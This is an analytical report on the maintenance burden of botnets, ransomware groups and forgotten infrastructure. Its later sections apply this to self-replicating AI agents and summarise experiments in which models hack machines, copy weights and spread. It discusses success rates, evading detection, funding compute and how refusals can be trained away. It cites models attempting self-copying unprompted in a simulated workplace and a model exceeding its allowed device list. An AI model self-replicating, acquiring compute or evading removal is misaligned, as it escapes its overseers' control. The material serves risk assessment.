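The researchers first asked people in general terms how they spent their time, and most described tedious maintenance. The largest booters use dozens of servers, which somebody has to rent, set up and keep working. Hosting companies ban booters, so the staff have to move everything to a new host. Payment companies limit or close booters' accounts. Customers complain when a payment fails or when they can't work out how to use the service. One provider admitted to customers that its service had recently been down for longer than it had been up, and promised servers from a new host within two days.

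Few competent people are willing to manage a booter's servers, and when one of them leaves, the booter can quickly lose its reputation and its customers. Many smaller booters resell the capacity of larger ones, so one resignation can affect several services.

Collier and colleagues found similar work in other kinds of cybercrime. The banking malware Zeus originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After its source code leaked, the program was worth little, and sellers began charging a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it. Criminal forums need moderators to approve posts and remove spam, and often pay them about $20 a month. Forums that lose their moderators tend to fill with spam or become unstable and go offline.

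Operators had automated little of this, partly because many lacked the technical skill, although one had written a program that spread incoming payments across several accounts. Automation was also hard because operators depended on legitimate companies that kept shutting them down, forcing them to set up again elsewhere. More capable software, including AI models, could make up for the lack of skill but would still depend on companies that shut such operations down.

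### Burnout

The work isn't always hard. One booter provider called it "autopilot" and said he could smoke cannabis in his chair and still make money. Another lost all motivation after almost a year of having to search for usable machines and filter the results every few hours. A member of a criminal chat channel wrote that he had owned a Mirai botnet but "got bored n deleted it".

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a later post about the research, says people are far more likely to leave this kind of crime through burnout than through the justice system. The evidence is largely qualitative, so it supports the general pattern better than any particular rate. Collier and colleagues suggest that police could exploit this burnout by making the work more tedious. A takedown forces a website's administrators to repeat all the setup work, even though the site's return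 may look like a failure for the police.

These findings apply only partly to other malicious programs. A booter sells to the public and loses customers within days if it stops working, while a program that quietly steals passwords has no such customers. The work of replacing lost machines and moving servers after a ban carries over best, because any botnet with a control server may need both. Collier and colleagues think their findings also apply to ransomware and criminal hosting, but their interviews covered only booters.

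### Conti's payroll

Conti was a much larger organisation. From 2020 onwards, it extorted money from companies and public bodies, and it relied on TrickBot and Emotet, two botnets that came back after takedowns. In February 2022 it publicly supported the Russian government, and a Ukrainian security researcher responded by leaking more than 168,000 of its internal messages.

A Conti manager wrote on 18 July 2021 that the group employed 62 people, and 12 days later he wrote that it employed 87, according to Krebs on Security (2022). The group also dismissed staff several times after security breaches. It isn't clear who belonged to Conti and who belonged to its partners. Krebs on Security treats a manager called Buza as Emotet's representative, with more than 50 programmers of his own. But Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up*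 (2022) lists him as one of Conti's technical managers and names someone else as its link to Emotet.

Conti was organised like a software company, with programmers, testers, system administrators, recruiters and negotiators, some of whom worked in offices. Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week. Their shifts overlapped so that somebody was always available to fix the botnet or answer a victim. Low-level staff complained of repetitive work and days without a break, and turnover was high.

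Defenders caused much of the repetition. A manager told a new tester that Microsoft updated Windows' built-in antivirus program about every four hours, so the group had to recheck its own programs after each update. Conti also spent several thousand dollars a month on commercial security software for these tests, according to the Center for Internet Security's *The Conti Leaks*. In July 2021, the group told some of its specialists to concentrate on Windows 11, then new.

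Estimates of Conti's costs range from about $140,000 to $430,000 a month. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) quotes one manager's budget of $146,294 a month for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. The security company Deep Instinct (2023) puts salaries and other expenses at $140,000 to $165,000 a month. Another security company, BreachQuest, estimated that the group spent $6 million between January 2021 and February 2022, or about $430,000 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*.

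Gray and colleagues labelled the Bitcoin addresses in the chats and counted $31.2 million in expenses, or about $1.6 million a month over the 20 months of messages. This is much higher than the manager's budget, partly because that budget covered only one part of the organisation. The higher total is a poor measure of upkeep costs because it probably also includes profits for senior members, one of whom received $1.2 million.

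People cost far more than equipment. At least 70% of the $31.2 million went to salaries and 12% to reimbursements, and the rest went to addresses used for both. In November 2021 an employee asked for $960 to renew servers for two weeks. That is about $2,100 a month, less than 2% of the manager's budget, though other employees may have paid for more servers.

These small bills still caused serious trouble. Several times a week, someone in the chats asked for money to pay overdue server or domain invoices. In September 2020, the same employee reported that the group had forgotten to pay for a domain and had probably lost the infected machines that depended on it. Check Point Research found that Conti fined one person $100 for a missed payment.

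### What the staff talked about

In *Conti Inc*, Ruellan, Paquet-Clouston and Garcia (2023) used software to sort the vocabulary of the chats into five topics. They analysed 137 people who had each written at least 100 relevant words. On average, 44.2% of a person's discussion was about business or management, including pay and recruitment. Another 31.8% was technical, and the remaining 24% mixed customer service with problem-solving. Only six people devoted 95% or more of their discussion to one topic.

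These percentages measure talk, which may differ from working time. A programmer can work for a week and write one message, while a manager's job is largely writing messages. The participants also included customers and outside partners. Ruellan and colleagues warn that Conti may be an outlier because most criminal groups are small and loosely organised.

### How often malware changes

Counting updates is another way to estimate the work. In *Lines of Malicious Code*, Lindorfer, Di Federico and colleagues followed 16 malicious programs from 11 families between September 2011 and April 2012. They ran each one for 15 minutes about once a day in a controlled environment, let it fetch updates from its operators, and compared each new version with the previous ones. This produced 381 different files. The table gives a selection. Files from the same program could overlap in time, so the last column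 doesn't show how often a new one appeared.

| Family | Days followed | Different files | Average time a file stayed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llac | 32 | 82 | 1.5 days |
| Cycbot | 73 | 69 | 2 days |
| OnlineGames | 87 | 47 | 4 days |
| Zeus (six programs) | 57–79 | 4–11 each | 6–27 days |
| Kelihos | 56 | 8 | 21 days |
| Banload | 87 | 3 | 29 days |

Most updates were small. Depending on the program, consecutive versions shared between 66% and 95% of their code on average. For Zeus, whose leaked source code allowed a better estimate, a typical update added 140 to 280 lines, which one programmer could plausibly write in a few days. Occasional updates added up to 9,000 lines.

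Counting malware files would greatly overstate how much work operators do, because they often repackage the same program to make it look new. *Malware Lineage in the Wild* (2017) examined 7,793 files from ten families and found 293 distinct versions, about one for every 27 files.

Antivirus detection seems to have prompted many of the updates. Lindorfer and colleagues checked every file with 43 antivirus products and found that more products recognised a file near the end of its use than at the start. The operators of Kelihos, among others, seemed to release a new file as soon as many products recognised the old one.

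These update rates apply only to malware that somebody was maintaining, because the researchers excluded programs that never updated and stopped following any that failed to reach their control server for more than two weeks. The figures are also old, and *MASCOT* (2025), a study of malware source code, warns that even trends published in 2017 may no longer hold.

The study therefore can't show what happens after updates stop, but abandoned programs can. Conficker's infected population took about 18 months to halve without any updates from its operators, while Kelihos's operators released a new file about once a week. The comparison is rough, because Conficker could still spread and survived mainly on neglected computers. But it suggests that operators update much more often than existing copies need to survive. Frequent updates probably do more to help a botnet infect new machines, including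 those with current antivirus software.

### Which work is needed for survival

The work in these studies has four main causes.

| Cause | Examples | Needed just to persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing surroundings | Supporting a new version of Windows, replacing failed servers | Yes |
| Active defenders | Testing against new antivirus updates, moving after a ban, replacing cleaned machines | Yes |
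| Customers | Answering complaints, setting up the program for a buyer, enforcing a service's rules | No |
| Money | Paying wages and renewals, collecting payments | Only if the program has bills |

A program that only has to persist faces just the first two causes, and it may survive for a long time without maintenance. Slammer spread for years with none. Neglect speeds up the removal of copies or slows the creation of new ones, but it doesn't necessarily end the program.

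The Conti chats give only a rough idea of how much work falls under these two causes. The technical and problem-solving topics together made up about 56% of the average person's discussion. Much of that concerned new attack tools or help for partners, which a program doesn't need to persist. But some of the management talk was about organising the people who did the upkeep. The share needed for survival is probably well below half, but nobody has measured it.

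### If the program has to earn its keep

Criminals maintain their programs for profit, so their workload may be a poor guide to how much work bare survival takes. Conti needed dozens of people because it was attacking hundreds of organisations and negotiating with them. Most of that work would be unnecessary if the only aim were to keep some copies running. This objection is largely right for worms on other people's computers, since the owners pay for the machines and electricity.

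The case for survival with little human work is weaker for a program on rented servers, because it needs an income, and earning one requires most of the tasks that bare survival avoids. The program has to sell something people will pay for, deal with customers when the product fails, and keep a payment account open. If the business is illegal or breaks a supplier's rules, the program also has to replace the accounts and servers that companies shut down. The booters faced all of these tasks on a much smaller scale than Conti.

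Salaries were Conti's largest cost. A program without human staff would avoid them, along with recruitment and holiday cover, but it would have to either go without the testing, repairs and renewals that Conti's employees did or do that work itself.

Even a well-funded group needs someone to notice when each bill is due and move money to the right account in time. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in likely income to Conti, more than twice the expenses they found, yet the group repeatedly fell behind on bills of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

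## Servers, domains and contracts that run on with no one in charge

Conti once lost a domain because nobody paid a small bill. Ordinary companies and public bodies also lose domains this way, and they keep paying for computers that nobody uses. In either case, programs can keep running for years without anyone looking after them.

### The old .mobi lookup server

Each internet domain ending, such as .com or .mobi, has traditionally had a lookup server that shows who registered a given domain. There is no standard way to find the right server, so developers usually write its address into their software. If the address later changes, the software still uses the old one.

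The .mobi lookup server moved to a new address some years ago, and its old domain apparently expired in December 2023. Murphy (2024), in *Hackers break .mobi after Whois domain expires*, reports that Identity Digital came to run .mobi through a series of acquisitions, which may help explain why nobody renewed the old domain.

watchTowr's *We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE* (2024) describes what happened when that security company bought the old domain for about $20. On 30 August 2024 its researchers started a lookup server there, expecting only a few outdated tools to use it. More than 76,000 internet addresses contacted it within a few hours. By 4 September the researchers had counted over 135,000 systems and 2.5 million queries, about 18 per system.

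Many queries came from mail servers, which look up senders' domains to filter spam. Some of those servers belonged to governments and armed forces. Universities, security companies and several issuers of website certificates were also using the old address. The certificate issuers relied on the lookup to find out who owned a .mobi domain, and watchTowr showed that one of them, GlobalSign, would have accepted a watchTowr email address as the contact for microsoft.mobi.

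By then, the old domain had been out of use for about eight months. Thousands of programs had evidently kept querying it without getting an answer, and the people responsible for them either hadn't noticed or didn't mind. A mail server can still deliver mail when one of its checks fails.

### Abandoned storage and forgotten backdoors

Companies also distribute software from rented online storage. In Amazon's S3 service, each storage space, called a bucket, has a unique name that is part of its web address. After an owner deleted a bucket, someone else could register the same name.

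watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* describes how the company registered about 150 abandoned addresses, starting in November 2024, for just over $400 in total. In two months the addresses received more than eight million requests, or about 1.5 a second, for software updates, complete programs, ready-made virtual machines and settings for network equipment. The requests came from government and military networks, banks and large companies. A 2012 security advisory on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed one of the addresses as the place to download a fix.

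Most abandoned storage buckets probably receive far fewer requests than this average of about 53,000, because the researchers looked for names connected with governments, big companies and widely used software, and registered those that seemed interesting. Some requests came from people clicking on old links. Not every request would have put the requester at risk, because two common Linux update tools check each package's digital signature and would have rejected a fake package.

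watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* deals with criminals who had lost track of their own infrastructure. Intruders often leave a web shell on a hacked website, a program that lets them control the site later. The authors of some web shells had secretly added a function that told them about each installation, so that they could use it too. Many of them later let the domains that received these messages expire. The researchers registered more than 40 such domains and heard from over 4,000 hacked systems, including the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court.

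The number of unattended web shells is unknown. One type accounted for more than 3,900 of the hacked sites, and it contacted its author's domain only when somebody opened its page in a browser. The shells' authors had clearly lost interest, much as PlugX's operators had when they gave up their control address, but the people opening those pages may have been other intruders who were still using the sites.

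watchTowr sells a service that finds exposed systems, so it benefits from alarming results, and all three studies are its own accounts of its own work. ICANN (2025), the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, confirmed that outsiders had registered the expired domains of old lookup servers and that this put internet users at risk. For the numbers, however, watchTowr is the only source.

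### Why software outlives the names it depends on

The three cases have the same cause. A developer writes a name into a program, and customers install copies on machines that the developer can't reach. The service later moves, and new versions of the program use the new name. Eventually somebody sees a bill for a domain that the company no longer uses and cancels the domain, which seems sensible because no list shows who still has the old version. Schneier, in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, presumes that software projects keep requesting updates from these buckets because nobody on the projects realises the buckets have been abandoned.

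A dead link normally returns an error message, but a lapsed name can start working again under a new owner. Old software can't detect the change unless it checks a signature. ICANN therefore urged the companies that run domain endings to keep the domains of retired lookup servers "indefinitely". That costs little per domain, but someone has to keep renewing a name for a service that no longer exists. Amazon took over the names of the roughly 150 buckets itself, and Shadowserver took over the web-shell domains.

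### Servers that nobody uses

Companies also forget entire computers. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, call a server comatose if it is switched on but has done no useful work for at least six months. In a sample of nearly 4,000 North American servers, 30% were comatose. They estimated that there were about 10 million worldwide, but the sample is a weak basis for a global figure because it came from customers of TSO Logic, a company that sells software for finding such servers.

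Two years later, *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) analysed a larger sample from the same company. Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week* gives its size as more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server with others. Among companies that had done nothing about the problem, about 25% of the physical servers were comatose, as were about 30% of the virtual machines in the sample.

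Koomey and Taylor describe a six-month measurement period but count only 5,760 quarter-hour intervals in it, which is 60 days. If the shorter period is correct, some of these servers may have been waiting for a quarterly or yearly job.

Managers can remove comatose servers quickly once an audit finds them. Four of the five original sites stayed in the study, and after their managers saw the data, the comatose share fell from 34% to 8% in a year. That is a half-life of just under six months, about a third of Conficker's. Some sites also added servers during the year, which would have lowered the percentage even without a clean-up.

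A company keeps paying to run an unused server until somebody checks on it. In a 2012 competition run by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, participants found about 20,000 comatose servers. Switching them off saved five megawatts of power for the servers and another four for cooling and other equipment. That is 450 watts per server, or about 3,900 kilowatt-hours a year. Many companies don't know how many servers they own, and Koomey and Taylor blame management more than technology for the problem.

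These percentages don't measure how many unattended programs there are. Some comatose servers had never been put to use, and a server running a forgotten program that still sends a report every night would count as idle or active rather than comatose. The studies do show that a company can pay to run a machine for months without knowing what it is for.

No later count on this scale seems to be public. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) assumes that servers in companies' own server rooms and other small data centres were busy 11% of the time in 2014 and will be busy 20% of the time in 2027. For the largest data centres, it assumes a rise from 45% to 50%. These figures are inputs to a model of electricity use, and a server that is rarely busy may still be doing something important.

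Servers for AI are probably harder to overlook. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, and the Laboratory assumes that an AI server draws 20% of its rated power when idle. An idle one would therefore use about two kilowatts, excluding cooling, or eight times as much as the average server in the 2012 competition.

A forgotten server that is never audited eventually reaches the end of its working life. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), a third of responding data-centre owners and operators said they usually replace servers every three years or less, and 18% said every six years or more. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes an average of five years for AI chips. Replacing a physical server forces somebody to decide what to do with the programs on it. But a virtual machine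 can move to the new hardware along with everything else on its host, so it may survive several replacements without anyone examining it.

### Programs stored on a blockchain

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers copy and update together. It remains available for as long as the blockchain runs, and no hosting company can delete it over an unpaid bill. But it runs only when somebody sends it a transaction and pays a fee.

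At the end of 2024, the Ethereum blockchain held about 41.2 million contracts that had not deleted themselves, according to *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025). Most contracts are used very little. *Not All State is Equal* covers 50.1 million contracts from Ethereum's start in 2015 to May 2025 and gives the time between the first and last use of each.

| Share of contracts | Time between first and last use |
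|---|---|
| 55% | Used in only one block, a batch of transactions added about every 12 seconds |
| 75% | Up to about 4.5 months |
| 95% | Up to about 1.85 years |

Much of this inactivity is not abandonment in the usual sense. People mass-produce contracts from templates, and ten pieces of code account for 51% of the total. Some contracts were made for a single transaction and had already completed it. The figures also understate how long contracts created shortly before May 2025 last, and any contract that seems dead could run again if somebody paid the fee.

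Meme coins, which are tokens created around a joke or trend, are a better example of abandoned projects. *MemeChain* (2026) examines 31,797 of them on Ethereum and three other blockchains. The researchers finished collecting the coins in mid-October 2024 and followed their transactions until mid-January 2025. Of these coins, 47% had no transactions after 15 December, and 11% had been active for a week or less in total. A month without transactions is weak evidence that a project is over, but the sample probably missed many older coins that had already disappeared.

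The creator of an Ethereum contract pays once to store it. Every node that keeps Ethereum's full current data must then store the contract indefinitely at its operator's expense, even if the contract is abandoned. Ng and Pérez (2025), in *The Future of Ethereum’s State*, report that nobody had used roughly 80% of this data for more than a year. *The Anatomy of Ethereum’s State Access*, a more recent analysis, similarly finds that, on average since late 2022, transactions had touched only 25% of the data within a year and 3% within 30 days.

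Most of the dormant data apparently belongs to contracts that people still use. *Analysis of Etherscan's labeled smart contracts* cites an estimate that contracts whose stored data has all gone untouched for 12 months hold only about 20% of all storage entries. In a set of about a million contracts labelled by the website Etherscan, the share was about 7%, so abandoned contracts are mostly obscure.

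Ethereum's developers are considering ways to reduce the burden on nodes. One is to remove inactive data from what every node must keep and let anyone restore it later with a proof that it existed. Another is to charge more for changing long-dormant data. Under the first proposal, an abandoned contract could become unusable until someone restored it, which would be the closest thing on Ethereum to an expired domain registration.

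### How long the money lasts

The table compares what ends each kind of unattended system. The period for rented servers is based on usual commercial practice, since there seem to be no public measurements.

| System | Who pays after the owner loses interest | What usually ends it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a rented server | The former owner, until the money runs out | An unpaid bill | Days or weeks after payment stops |
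| Domain name | Nobody, because the owner paid in advance | An expired registration | At the end of the paid period |
| Unused company server | The company, often without knowing | An audit or a hardware refresh | Within about a year of an audit, otherwise often after three to six years |
| Smart contract | Node operators for storage, users for each run | The end of the blockchain or a change in its rules | No fixed limit |

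For a program on a rented server, the time left is a simple division:

T = B / c

A program with $600 available and a bill of $50 a month stops after a year, however well it is written. The only ways to extend that time are to cut the cost or bring in money, and an AI agent that paid for its own computing would have the same two options.

The formula doesn't apply when somebody else pays without knowing it, such as the owner of a computer with Conficker or a company with a comatose server. Survival then depends on whether the person who pays has a reason to look. A rented server comes with a monthly bill, which gives the company a regular chance to notice it, although a small charge is easy to miss among hundreds of others. A server the company bought years ago has no bill of its own, and its electricity is included in the building's total.

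## What a self-replicating AI agent needs to keep running

A self-replicating AI agent has to find or pay for a computer that can run an AI model, which is a much greater demand than any worm makes. Mirai could run on a cheap camera. An AI agent has two parts: the model, which reads and writes text, and a smaller program, the harness, which carries out the model's instructions on the computer and reports the results back to it. To keep running, each copy needs:

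- model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, or access to a model that someone else runs
- software that loads the weights and runs the model on the chips in that machine
- hardware with enough memory to hold the weights
- electricity and a network connection
- money to pay for all this, or access to machines that other people pay for

Suitable hardware is the scarcest thing a self-replicating agent needs. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested models from Qwen, a Chinese family of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The largest had 122 billion parameters and took up about 119 gigabytes. It ran on two Nvidia H100 chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 for a 30-day month. Two smaller models each ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that rents for $720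 to $1,440 a month.

The most capable models need far more. Some may have over 5 trillion parameters, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights of such a model would fill the memory of about eight servers with eight H100 chips each. Renting those 64 chips at the same prices would cost $115,000 to $184,000 a month, about as much as one Conti manager budgeted for 81 people.

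| Need | Worm | Agent that calls a company's model | Agent with its own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it has to copy | Usually a small file | A few text files and a public program | Up to hundreds of gigabytes or more |
| Hardware | Almost any machine with the right weakness | A small server | AI chips, or many small devices working together |
| Regular bills | None on other people's machines | The server and the use of the model | Rent, unless someone else pays |
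| Who can stop every copy at once | Whoever holds a shared control server or off switch, if there is one | The company that runs the model | Nobody, unless the copies share something else |

### Agents that depend on a company's model

An agent that calls a company's model over the internet is by far the easiest to copy. Anyone can download a popular harness, so the only files unique to one agent are its instructions, notes and history. These can total about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth of the size of the largest Qwen model's files. Some AI safety researchers call an agent that spreads this way a personality self-replicator, because it copies its character, but not the model, to a new machine.

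If an agent uses a company's hosted model, the company can close the agent's account and stop every copy that uses it at once. A defender who has seized a botnet's control server has the same power, but the company doesn't have to seize anything first. The agent also stops if nobody pays for its use of the model. Companies also retire old models, so an agent that always requests the same one will eventually get an error.

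But a company has to notice the agent before it can act. Requests from a self-replicating agent can look much like those from any other automated service, especially if the agent does no obvious harm. The agent can also switch to another company's model or an open-weight one, because its text files work with any model that is capable enough. When researchers debated this in early 2026, they usually replied that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, so the few companies with better models could together stop these agents. That argument has weakened as open-weight models have improved.

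### From separate skills to working copies

The first broad measurement was RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025. The tasks covered obtaining resources and model weights, setting up copies, and keeping those copies running for long periods. The team tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, though all were improving rapidly. The models were weakest at setting up copies of themselves and keeping access.

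The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups. This measure was generous because a task counted as a success if the model completed it at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of doing that. The tests also scored each skill separately, but a copy can only last if all of its skills work together.

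Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested in a single task whether agents could break into a machine and copy a model onto it. They gave each agent a target machine with one deliberately simple weakness. A run succeeded if a new copy of a model answered requests on the target. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model that ran the agent | Available as | Successful runs | Success rate |
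|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Company service | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Company service | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Company service | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Company service | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Company service | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open weights | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open weights | 16 of 48 | 33% |

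The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest open-weight Qwen model instead. If a company closed the account behind the original agent, the copies it had already installed would keep running, though with a less capable model.

Refusals matter more for survival than the table shows, because a copy that refuses to continue leaves no descendants. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting these as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. But refusals are an unreliable barrier in open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

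The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In one demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model spread from a first machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test. In a separate series, the largest Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about once in 1,000 tries, but copies can try again for as long as they keep their machine.

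### A week on an isolated network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, ran the longest of these experiments. They built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single AI chip and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household devices. The researchers had given the machines common weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time, without human help.

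On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also used published descriptions to exploit three weaknesses that became public only after its model's training had ended, which a conventional worm can't do.

The worm had no account with any AI company. It ran the model on captured machines that had AI chips, and copies on weaker machines sent their questions to those machines. Guan and colleagues stress that this leaves no single point whose removal would stop the worm. But a copy on a weaker machine, such as a camera, is useless if it can't reach a machine that runs the model, so the machines with AI chips are partly comparable to a botnet's control servers. Removing all the machines with AI chips would disable the whole population, even if most copies were still in place.

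### Small models on household devices

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether an agent could run without expensive chips. They concluded that small models might be months away from spreading across household devices by themselves. Such an agent would spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but would be hard to shut down.

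Nolan describes an experiment that only concerned hardware, in which researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. The model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. If copying the agent to a new device took 100,000 tokens of output, generating them would take about three days.

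Another experiment tested a simplified version of the complete sequence on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to manage all the steps, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Their forecast is about scores on a simplified test, and the devices in people's homes vary more than the test machines did.

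Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the study as "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports his objections that the researchers' own software started the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The missing login is the most serious objection, because an agent can only spread to devices it can get into. The explicit instructions matter less, since a criminal could give the same ones. Zhou and Freeman call their results an upper bound and say that a full rogue replicator does not yet exist.

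In a more modest test at home, Saxton gave a model with 1 billion parameters control of three devices through a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It followed his rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list and did not exist. The model was far smaller than the ones Anthropic tested, so this is weak evidence about them, but this kind of mistake could end a chain of copies when nobody is there to correct it.

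All the agents in these experiments were told to copy themselves, so the results don't show whether one would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the models they tested attempted it under pressure in a simulated workplace. But the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even as success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Many AI assistants also stop to ask for permission, and an agent won't spread while it waits for an absent owner to answer.

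### Nobody has tested removal

These experiments measured how well agents make new copies (b in the condition b ≥ r). They did not measure the removal rate, r, because no owner was cleaning machines and no defender was hunting for copies. The Palisade targets had no intrusion detection or other layers of defence. Guan and colleagues also chose not to make their worm hard to detect, so their results give little evidence of how a criminal's version would fare against active defenders.

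Seven days is also too short to measure a half-life of months. If copies had a half-life of 90 days, about 5% would disappear in a week, or one in a population of 20. A researcher who saw one loss, or none, could not tell whether the half-life was three months or ten years. The copies' surroundings also changed little, since no test lasted long enough for a company to retire an interface or for most access keys and certificates to expire.

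As a rough guide, removal shrinks a population of AI agents if the copies' half-life is shorter than the time the population would take to double without losses, and holds it steady if the two are equal. In the Dutch-led experiment, the median Mirai infection lasted 66 hours even among home customers who got no notice. If AI agents on household devices disappeared that quickly, a doubling time of three days would be too slow for them to persist. At Conficker's half-life of 18 months, removal would hardly slow their growth.

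Which of these is the better guide depends on the device and its owner. A restart removed Mirai but might not remove an agent whose files are on disk. But a TV box running an AI model may become too slow to play video, which gives its owner a reason to reset it or throw it away.

A model that runs on several devices has an additional weakness. If it needs all 15 boxes, its half-life is a fifteenth of a single box's. If each box had Conficker's half-life, the model would run for a median of just over five weeks, unless it could replace lost boxes.

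### Whether large copies are too easy to find

AI safety researchers disagree about how much the need for upkeep would limit self-replicating agents. Sceptics point out that the largest Qwen model is so big that copying it would take more than 26 hours at an upload speed of 10 megabits a second, which is typical of a slow home connection. The copy would then occupy expensive chips that their owner usually wants to use.

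Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle see the file transfers and the load on the chips. They doubt that this would be enough to expose an agent, because companies that work with AI routinely move large models around. In their tests, making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. The ten-day figure comes from ordinary intrusions, many of which use little computing power, so owners might notice a stolen AI server sooner. But even if owners noticed within a day, an agent would have time to make other copies.

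Speed helps an agent only if there are more machines to take over. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with AI chips. Few servers on the internet have suitable chips, though their number is growing and capable models are getting smaller. Household devices are much more common and less closely watched, but they are slow. Model size therefore limits how many machines an agent can run on more clearly than it limits how long each copy survives.

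### Whether an agent could pay its way

A rented machine has no hostile owner, but the agent has to pay for it. An agent with $10,000 could run on two rented H100 chips for about seven to twelve weeks. To last longer, it would have to earn money, which is probably a lot of trouble, judging by the work of running a booter. People have set up agents to trade, do odd jobs or sell digital tokens. Many of these agents have failed, and it is hard to tell real successes from advertising.

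Sceptics also argue that it is easier to stop an agent from buying computing than to stop it from committing crimes. An agent might take money from victims anywhere in the world, but it has to spend that money with a supplier, and governments can require suppliers to check who their customers are. Others reply that some companies rent out AI chips with hardly any checks, that many chips are already in private hands, and that some countries might not enforce stricter rules. Controls on suppliers would probably keep an agent from renting chips on a large scale, but a few copies might still find somewhere to run.

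An agent that runs on hijacked machines, as botnets do, doesn't have to pay for them, and Guan and colleagues stress that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. But the owner of a hijacked machine may clean it at any time. An agent can rarely avoid both the bill and this risk. The exception is a machine whose owner keeps paying for it without checking on it, such as a forgotten company server, but few of those can run a large model.

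### Whether fragile software would stop it

The software that runs AI models has to match the machine's chips, drivers and operating system, and a small mismatch can prevent it from starting. In the Palisade tests, getting this software to work was often harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 took control of the target in all 37 runs and copied the weights in 32. It started the software in 26 of those, but only six copies answered requests. The smaller Qwen model copied its weights in 27 runs and started the software in only 16.

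Three months after Opus 4.5 came out, its successor got the software started in 34 of 36 runs, and 29 copies answered. Zhou and Freeman found that a model of only 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The problem is real, but it has become much smaller in a short time.

Once a copy works, it may need little maintenance. In most of the successful Palisade runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the first machine, and the new copy had everything it needed to run the model, so changes elsewhere wouldn't stop it. In the others, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website, whose owner could remove the file.

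Software rot is a greater danger to an agent that keeps moving, because every new copy is a fresh installation, and many old programs fail when they are installed. A conventional worm avoids most of this danger because its program is small and needs little from the machine it runs on. An AI agent can't avoid it that way, but it may be able to read the error message and try something else. Its survival depends heavily on how well it can repair its own software.

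### Whether adaptation makes up for slowness

Botnets persisted with no intelligence, but they are weaker evidence that AI agents will last than people who often cite them suggest, because an agent may make far fewer attempts to copy itself. One server infected with Slammer made about 1.9 billion attempts a month, while an AI agent that spent an hour on each attempt would make only 720. If owners removed 20% of copies a month, at least one in 3,600 of the agents' attempts would have to succeed for the population to hold steady. Nobody knows how often attempts would succeed outside the laboratory.

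An agent that adapts has a better chance on each attempt, because it isn't limited to one weakness. It also wouldn't necessarily run out of targets as Slammer did, because it might find weaknesses in new software.

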